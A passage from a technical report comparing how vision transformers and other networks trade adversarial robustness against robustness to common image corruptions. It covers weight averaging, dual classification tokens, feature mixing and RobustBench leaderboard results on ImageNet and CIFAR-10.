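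Some of the gain might come from averaging itself rather than adversarial training. Fuller and colleagues fine-tuned standard ViT-Bs with different learning rates, and averaging their weights gave 30.9% on ImageNet-C, compared with 28.7% for the best single network. Using several kinds of self-supervised training to make the networks more varied raised this to 32.3%. Clean accuracy stayed near 79% throughout. These scores are far lower than the 64.5% above, so the two groups probably ran different versions of the test. Still, the 2.2-point gain from averaging standard networks is close to the 2.4 points Croce and colleagues got with robust ones, so a soup of standard networks would be a useful control for their result.

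The gain over the best single network in the average can be even smaller. In *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), an average of 70 fine-tuned CLIP networks scored 51.4% over five natural test sets, none of which measured corruption robustness, while the best of the networks tested individually scored 50.7%.

### Choosing a mixture from 100 images

Someone who knows what kind of damage to expect can choose a good mixture with about 100 labelled images. Croce and colleagues chose mixtures using 10, 30, 100, 300 and 500 labelled images, 50 times for each number, and tested each chosen mixture on 500 other images. With 100 images or more, accuracy was high and varied little between repeats.

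A hundred images are better for ranking the mixtures than for measuring one network's accuracy precisely, since the standard error at 70% accuracy is 4.6 points. All the mixtures are tested on the same images, so a difficult batch lowers all the scores together and has less effect on their ranking.

The best proportions also depend on the corruption and its severity. For pixelation and JPEG compression, the best mixture had less of the clean copy and more of a robust network as severity increased. The ℓ1 copy helped most with pixelation and the ℓ∞ network with JPEG compression. Robust networks were already known to do well on these two corruptions. The researchers charted the best mixtures for all 15 corruptions but reported accuracy only as an average, so their results do not show how well a mixture does on fog or low contrast.

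Halving the perturbation budgets of all the attacks used in fine-tuning raised the fixed mixture's ImageNet-C score from 66.8% to 69.1%, but lowered its ImageNet-R score from 53.8% to 51.4%. Quartering them gave 67.4% on ImageNet-C. These results only weakly support the earlier finding that small budgets work better for corruptions, because the score varies so much between equally good mixtures.

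Croce and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for the chosen mixtures, so these results do not show that the mixtures resist attacks. The ImageNet-C mixtures are unlikely to resist them strongly because they consist mostly of the clean copy.

### A switch made of 768 numbers

Rebuffi and colleagues found a way for a standard and a robust network to share nearly all their weights, which also makes the two easy to mix. A ViT turns each patch of the image into a vector, called a token, and adds one extra learned vector, the classification token. In their ViT-B, the final classifier averages the patch tokens, so the classification token affects the prediction only through attention.

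They gave the network two versions of it, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The two tokens serve as adapters. Each token has 768 numbers, while the network has about 86 million weights. Writing ψ for the shared weights and φ for the tokens, the training loss is

$$\alpha\,L\big(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\mathrm{clean}}),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big)$$

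With α = 0.4, the results were as follows. Robust accuracy is for the 40-step attack at 4/255.

| ViT-B | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.6 | 0 | 64.5 |
| Adversarial training | 76.9 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| Two tokens, using the clean one | 83.8 | about 0 | 69.9 |
| Two tokens, using the adversarial one | 78.3 | 52.2 | 56.7 |

Changing 768 weights makes an accurate network with no adversarial robustness fairly robust to attacks, but it then does 13 points worse on ImageNet-C. The two versions have the same architecture and training images and share more than 99.99% of their weights, so a poorly matched baseline is unlikely to explain the gap in corruption robustness.

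The separate tokens are essential, since a ViT-B trained on clean and attacked images with everything shared reached 82.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Pyramid training also shares every weight, so it may have the same weakness. The result does not prove that pyramid-trained networks are vulnerable, because the pyramid attack is different, but it does show that avoiding batch normalisation is not enough to protect a ViT.

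It also changes Xie and Yuille's explanation of the same failure in ResNets, that clean and attacked images need separate normalisation statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with shared statistics and separated only the learned scales and offsets that follow them. It was as robust as one with fully separate normalisation layers. The benefit seems to come from having some trainable weights for each kind of image. The researchers have no theoretical explanation for why so few are enough.

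### The path between the two tokens

Averaging the two tokens avoids having to choose between them for each image:

$$\phi=\beta\,\phi_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

All the other weights are already the same, so this is a soup of the two modes. The researchers also tried an ensemble, which runs the network once with each token and averages the predicted probabilities, with β as the share of the clean prediction. It takes twice the compute. These are the accuracies in per cent along both paths:

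| β | Soup, clean | Soup, ImageNet-C | Ensemble, clean | Ensemble, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean token) | 83.76 | 69.92 | 83.76 | 69.92 |
| 0.9 | 83.69 | 70.07 | 83.73 | 69.99 |
| 0.7 | 83.05 | 69.27 | 83.62 | 70.04 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 64.74 | 83.24 | 69.79 |
| 0.3 | 79.74 | 59.73 | 82.15 | 68.57 |
| 0.1 | 78.63 | 57.26 | 79.97 | 64.14 |
| 0 (adversarial token) | 78.25 | 56.67 | 78.25 | 56.67 |

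Accuracy does not collapse along this path, as it does between separately trained networks. Near the adversarial end, ImageNet-C accuracy falls up to about one percentage point below a straight line between the accuracies at the two ends, so the path narrowly fails the strict condition for linear mode connectivity. At β = 0.7, ImageNet-C accuracy is more than three percentage points above that line.

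One intermediate soup, at β = 0.9, beats both ends on corruptions, but only by 0.15 points. The researchers found that point from the test scores of one trained network, so the advantage is too small to rely on. The best β differs on other test sets. The ImageNet-R score is highest at β = 0.5, where it reaches 55.6%, compared with 54.4% at the clean end and 55.2% at the adversarial end. The score on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, is highest at the clean end. Averaged over all eight sets, the best soup scores 61.23% and the clean token alone 61.18%.

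Almost all of the improvement over standard training therefore comes from training on both kinds of image. This raised ImageNet-C accuracy at the clean end by 5.5 points, and choosing the best β added 0.15. Joint training moved the trade-off curve on which β selects a point. At the clean end, it also raised accuracy on clean images. At the robust end, the network gained 1.2 points on ImageNet-C but lost 4 points of robust accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training.

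Lowering the loss weight α from 1 to 0.4 improved both clean accuracy with the clean token and robust accuracy with the adversarial token. Below 0.4, robust accuracy kept improving, but clean accuracy fell.

No published point on this path matches the robust accuracy of the purely adversarial ViT-B. Even the adversarial end reaches only 52.2%, compared with 56.2% for that model, or 49.6% compared with 54.2% under a stronger set of attacks that includes AutoAttack. Going slightly past the adversarial end, to β = −0.05, raised robust accuracy only from 52.19% to 52.26%.

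At the middle of the path (β = 0.5), the soup scores 64.7% on ImageNet-C, the same as a standard ViT-B, and is only 1.2 points less accurate on clean images. If it also kept a good part of its robust accuracy, it would be a single robust network that handles corruptions as well, on average, as a standard one. But the paper plots robust accuracy between the two ends only as curves, without the numbers needed to tell how much remains. The soup also scores 5 points lower on ImageNet-C than its own clean mode.

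The ensemble looks even more promising. It reaches 64.1% on ImageNet-C with only a tenth of the weight on the clean prediction, and it might stay fairly robust to attacks. If an attack makes the clean mode put all its probability on one wrong class, that adds 0.1 to the class in the average. The ensemble is still right if 0.9 times the adversarial mode's lead for the correct class over that wrong class is more than 0.1, which means a lead of at least about 11 percentage points. Rebuffi and colleagues found better combinations of clean and robust accuracy with ensembles than with soups. AutoAttack results for these ensembles, reported next to their ImageNet-C scores, would be one of the most useful missing measurements on this question.

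### Mixing features and merging during training

*Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers* (Li and Xu, 2023) introduced TORA-ViT, which combines internal features instead of weights. It adds two small modules to each block of a frozen, pretrained ViT-B, one trained on clean images and one on attacked images. An attention step then sets how much of each module's output to use in each part of the image. The parameter λ controls the weight of the loss on attacked images when training that step.

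| λ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 1/255 (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| 0.9 | 80.3 | 57.5 | 41.6 |

Corruption error rises with robustness to attacks, even though the attacks are only a quarter of the usual size. The robust accuracies are therefore not comparable with results at 4/255. The mCE values are also best compared only with each other, because Li and Xu describe 19 corruptions instead of the usual 15. Each setting needs some new training, so the results come from a series of networks rather than one adjustable network.

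More recent work has tried to merge networks during training. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, trained two copies of CLIP, one with TeCoA's objective and one with FARE's, and kept a running average of their weights as the final model. Extra loss terms keep the copies' outputs on clean images similar, because copies with different objectives otherwise drift apart and their average becomes unstable. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier method that merged a clean specialist with a robust one and had to keep overwriting both with the merged weights. Their own two copies are both adversarially trained, so their method combines two kinds of robustness and does not test whether a robust network can recover a standard one's accuracy in fog.

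The effect of adversarial training can also be adjusted afterwards in language models. *MixAT* (2025) reports an experiment in which adversarial training changed a model only through a small set of added weights. The researchers then scaled the effect of these weights from zero to 1.5 times its trained strength. As the scale increased, attacks succeeded less often, but the model gradually became less useful. Between half and full strength, the model was fairly robust and lost little usefulness, so scaling allowed a good compromise but did not remove the trade-off.

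## What public robustness leaderboards show

Judging whether a network can both resist attacks and handle corruptions requires both scores for the same network, which papers rarely publish. RobustBench, a leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, tests both kinds of robustness with fixed procedures. Almost none of the ImageNet networks in its public collection appear in both rankings, so the fact that none ranks high on both is weak evidence of a conflict.

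### How a network gets onto the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks separately by their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, under ℓ2 attacks and on common corruptions. CIFAR-10 has all three rankings, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet lack the ℓ2 one. A companion library, the Model Zoo, distributes the weights of most of the ranked networks.

Entrants need a public paper and must share their network's weights, though they can do so privately. The maintainers then repeat the test themselves. They accept only networks that meet three conditions:

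- The output must generally have a nonzero gradient with respect to the pixels, because the strongest attacks follow that gradient.
- The network must give the same output every time it sees the same image.
- It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because attackers would then struggle to compute gradients through it.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

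AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest damaging change, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Square Attack uses less information than the other attacks, so it should rarely succeed where they fail. AutoAttack displays a warning that the result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points. The maintainers added this warning after testing a network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

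The corruption rankings use plain average accuracy instead of mCE.

### The leading ImageNet networks under attack

Besides networks from Liu and colleagues and from Singh and colleagues, the top of the ℓ∞ ranking contains entries from three other papers. *MIMIR* (2023) uses masked image modelling, as masked autoencoders do. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network's internal features after training. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. These are the first eight entries in Croce and colleagues' Model Zoo as of May 2026, for a budget of 4/255:

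| Rank | Source | Architecture | Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *MIMIR* | Swin-L | Masked image modelling for robustness | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | Adversarial training | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | *MeanSparse* | Swin-L | Change made after training | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| 4 | *MixedNUTS* | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | Mixture of two networks | 81.5 | 58.5 |
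| 5 | Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial training | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| 6 | *MeanSparse* | ConvNeXt-L | Change made after training | 77.9 | 58.2 |
| 7 | Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | Adversarial training from pretrained weights | 77.0 | 57.7 |
| 8 | Liu and colleagues | Swin-B | Adversarial training | 76.2 | 56.2 |

The list does not record extra data, but Liu and colleagues' Swin-L probably started from ImageNet-21K weights.

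The exact order at the top means little. If the test used 5,000 images, as in the library's example command, first and second place differ by six images. The list is also incomplete. Its newest entries date from 2024, and it omits AdvXL's ViT-g, which reached 71.0% under the same attack budget.

*MixedNUTS* resembles the ensembles of clean and adversarial modes that Rebuffi and colleagues tested. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, and its robust accuracy is 1.1 points lower. If the mixture also kept the accurate network's corruption accuracy, it would be a promising way around the conflict, but the corruption ranking does not include it.

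### The leading ImageNet networks on corruptions

The corruption ranking has only 12 entries in the Model Zoo. The table leaves out three of them, all ResNet-50s with scores between 39.9% and 52.5%.

| Rank | Architecture | Method | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeiT-B | not stated in the list | 81.4 | 67.6 |
| 2 | DeiT-S | not stated in the list | 79.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 | ResNet-50 | NoisyMix: augmentation, stability training and added noise | 76.9 | 53.3 |
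| 4 | ResNet-50 | not stated in the list | 76.9 | 52.9 |
| 6 | ResNet-50 | AugMix | 77.3 | 49.3 |
| 7 | ResNet-50 | Ordinary and stylised images | 75.0 | 45.8 |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | Standard training | 76.7 | 39.5 |
| 11 | Wide-ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 68.6 | 36.1 |
| 12 | AlexNet | Standard training | 56.2 | 21.1 |

The Wide-ResNet-50 from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) is the only entry labelled as trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and it scores below the standard ResNet-50. It appears to be the same network that ranks 24th of 30 in the ℓ∞ ranking, with 38.1% robust accuracy.

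The only other network in both ImageNet lists is the standard ResNet-50, which scores 0% under attack. The two networks have different architectures, so the 3.4-point difference between them on ImageNet-C is not strictly a corruption gap. It probably understates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images, since Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap between their two versions of Wide-ResNet-50, though their standard version was unusually strong.

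### How a newer architecture hides the gap

Liu and colleagues' results show roughly where a newer robust network would stand in the corruption ranking. They reported 1−mCE instead of accuracy, but dividing a network's average error by AlexNet's 78.9% gives its approximate mCE. For the standard ResNet-50, an error of 60.5% gives an mCE of 76.7%, or 23.3 as 1−mCE, exactly their published score. For the robust Wide-ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 19.0, close to their 18.5.

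Working backwards from their scores gives these estimates:

| Network | 1−mCE | Estimated ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 23.3 | 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 40.7 | 53 |
| ConvNeXt-L, standard | 55.4 | 65 |

The robust ConvNeXt-L, fifth in the ℓ∞ ranking, would be about level with the third and fourth entries in the corruption ranking. It would beat the standard ResNet-50 by nearly 14 points, but most of that lead comes from replacing a ResNet with a ConvNeXt and its newer training recipe. The standard ConvNeXt-L would take second place, about 12 points above the robust one, so within the same architecture the adversarially trained model is still less robust to corruptions.

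### Distribution shift on CIFAR-10

Croce and colleagues used their collection to study how robust networks perform when test images differ from the training data. The Model Zoo then held 39 ℓ∞ networks, 17 ℓ2 networks and 7 networks made for corruptions, all for CIFAR-10. They tested them on three altered versions of CIFAR-10:

- CIFAR-10-C, with the usual corruptions.
- CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set of the same kind.
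- CINIC-10, which takes images of the same classes from another source.

Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on these datasets too. On CIFAR-10-C, robust networks often did much better than the standard network, especially those trained against ℓ2 attacks. The paper plots these results but gives no correlation coefficients in its main text. It also notes that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher clean accuracy, which could explain much of the pattern.

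ℓ∞-robust networks were worse than standard ones at recognising when an image belonged to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Extra data can help standard networks with this task, but it did not similarly help robust ones.

### Networks with both scores on CIFAR-10

RobustBench's corruption ranking can be used to check these findings network by network. In August 2025 it had 23 entries, eight of which also have a robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 lists. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Six of the eight networks come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* or *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The other two come from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large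 Perturbation Bounds* (both 2022).

| Source | Architecture | Attack | Extra data | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | yes | 95.7 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | yes | 94.7 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | no | 90.9 | 74.5 | 84.9 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | yes | 92.2 | 66.6 | 82.8 |
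| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | yes | 91.1 | 65.9 | 81.8 |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation* | WideResNet-34-10 | ℓ∞ | no | 88.7 | 57.8 | 80.1 |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training* | WideResNet-34-10 | ℓ∞ | no | 85.3 | 58.0 | 76.8 |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | no | 85.3 | 57.1 | 76.4 |
| Standard network | WideResNet-28-10 | none | no | 94.8 | 0 | 73.5 |

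All eight robust networks beat the standard network on corruptions, but the standard network ranks last. The five ℓ∞ networks rank 18th to 22nd. The top two, an ensemble of pruned networks and a network trained with NoisyMix, both score 92.8%, ten points above the best ℓ∞ network. A much smaller network with standard training and AugMix scores 86.6%.

The first network in the table comes closest to doing well in both rankings. It is fourth in the Model Zoo's ℓ2 list and twelfth on corruptions, and it is slightly more accurate than the standard network on clean images. But it is also far larger than the standard network and was trained with extra data, so its results do not show that the conflict has disappeared within a single architecture.

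Among the five ℓ∞ networks, corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy more closely than it follows robust accuracy. The networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy and by CIFAR-10-C score. Each loses between 8.5 and 9.4 points on corrupted images, while the standard network loses 21. Adversarial training may therefore limit the average damage from corruptions on CIFAR-10, but its lower clean accuracy offsets part of this benefit.

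### What extra data adds, and what it leaves out

Two pairs of models in the table come close to a controlled test of extra data, because the models in each pair share a paper, an architecture and an attack. With ℓ∞ training, extra data raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and CIFAR-10-C accuracy by 5.5. With ℓ2 training, the gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points. In a similar ℓ∞ pair on CIFAR-100, extra data raised accuracy by 8.3 points on clean images and 6.5 on corrupted ones.

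These pairs also help to judge the earlier estimates of how generated images might affect accuracy on foggy images. One estimate assumed that corruption accuracy would rise by as many points as clean accuracy, and the other that corruption errors would fall by the same proportion as clean errors. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ pair, clean errors fell by 40% but corruption errors by only 23%, so the first, more cautious assumption fits better. The comparison is limited because the pairs used a different kind of extra data and the scores are averages over all corruptions, not just fog.

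Such averages can hide large differences, as an example in the Model Zoo's documentation shows. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. The standard WideResNet-28-10 scored 74.4%, and three ℓ∞-robust networks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. The network that scored 31.1%, from Carmon and colleagues, has the same architecture as the standard one and was trained on 500,000 additional images. Even with the extra images, it scored 43 points lower than the standard network. The example does not show how it would have scored without them.

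### Missing entries and unmatched networks

The submission form asks entrants to choose one kind of test (ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks or corruptions), and the result covers only that test. A team that trains a network to resist ℓ∞ attacks has little reason to submit it for corruptions too. Liu and colleagues' networks do not appear in the corruption ranking, so their absence does not mean that they failed the test.

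The two ImageNet rankings also come from different periods. The newest entry in the Model Zoo's corruption list is from April 2022, while the top eight ℓ∞ entries are all from 2023 or later. The corruption list mostly compares ways of training ResNet-50.

Networks in one ranking can differ in architecture, size, data, augmentation and training length at once. The ImageNet-C project's own ranking, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, fixes some of these by including only methods that use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, at a standard image size. This isolates the effect of the training method better, but it excludes the large transformers that this report is about.

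Technical choices also affect the rankings. Until May 2022, RobustBench resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already the right size, and correcting this swapped the top two entries. That month it also added 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 12 corruptions, including fog, that use scene geometry to look more realistic. This set can reveal networks that do well only on ImageNet-C's particular effects, but RobustBench still ranks entries by their ImageNet-C scores.

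Croce and colleagues also publish CIFAR-10 accuracy for each corruption and severity, so readers can check directly whether the ℓ2 network with 88.2% average accuracy still does badly in fog and low contrast.
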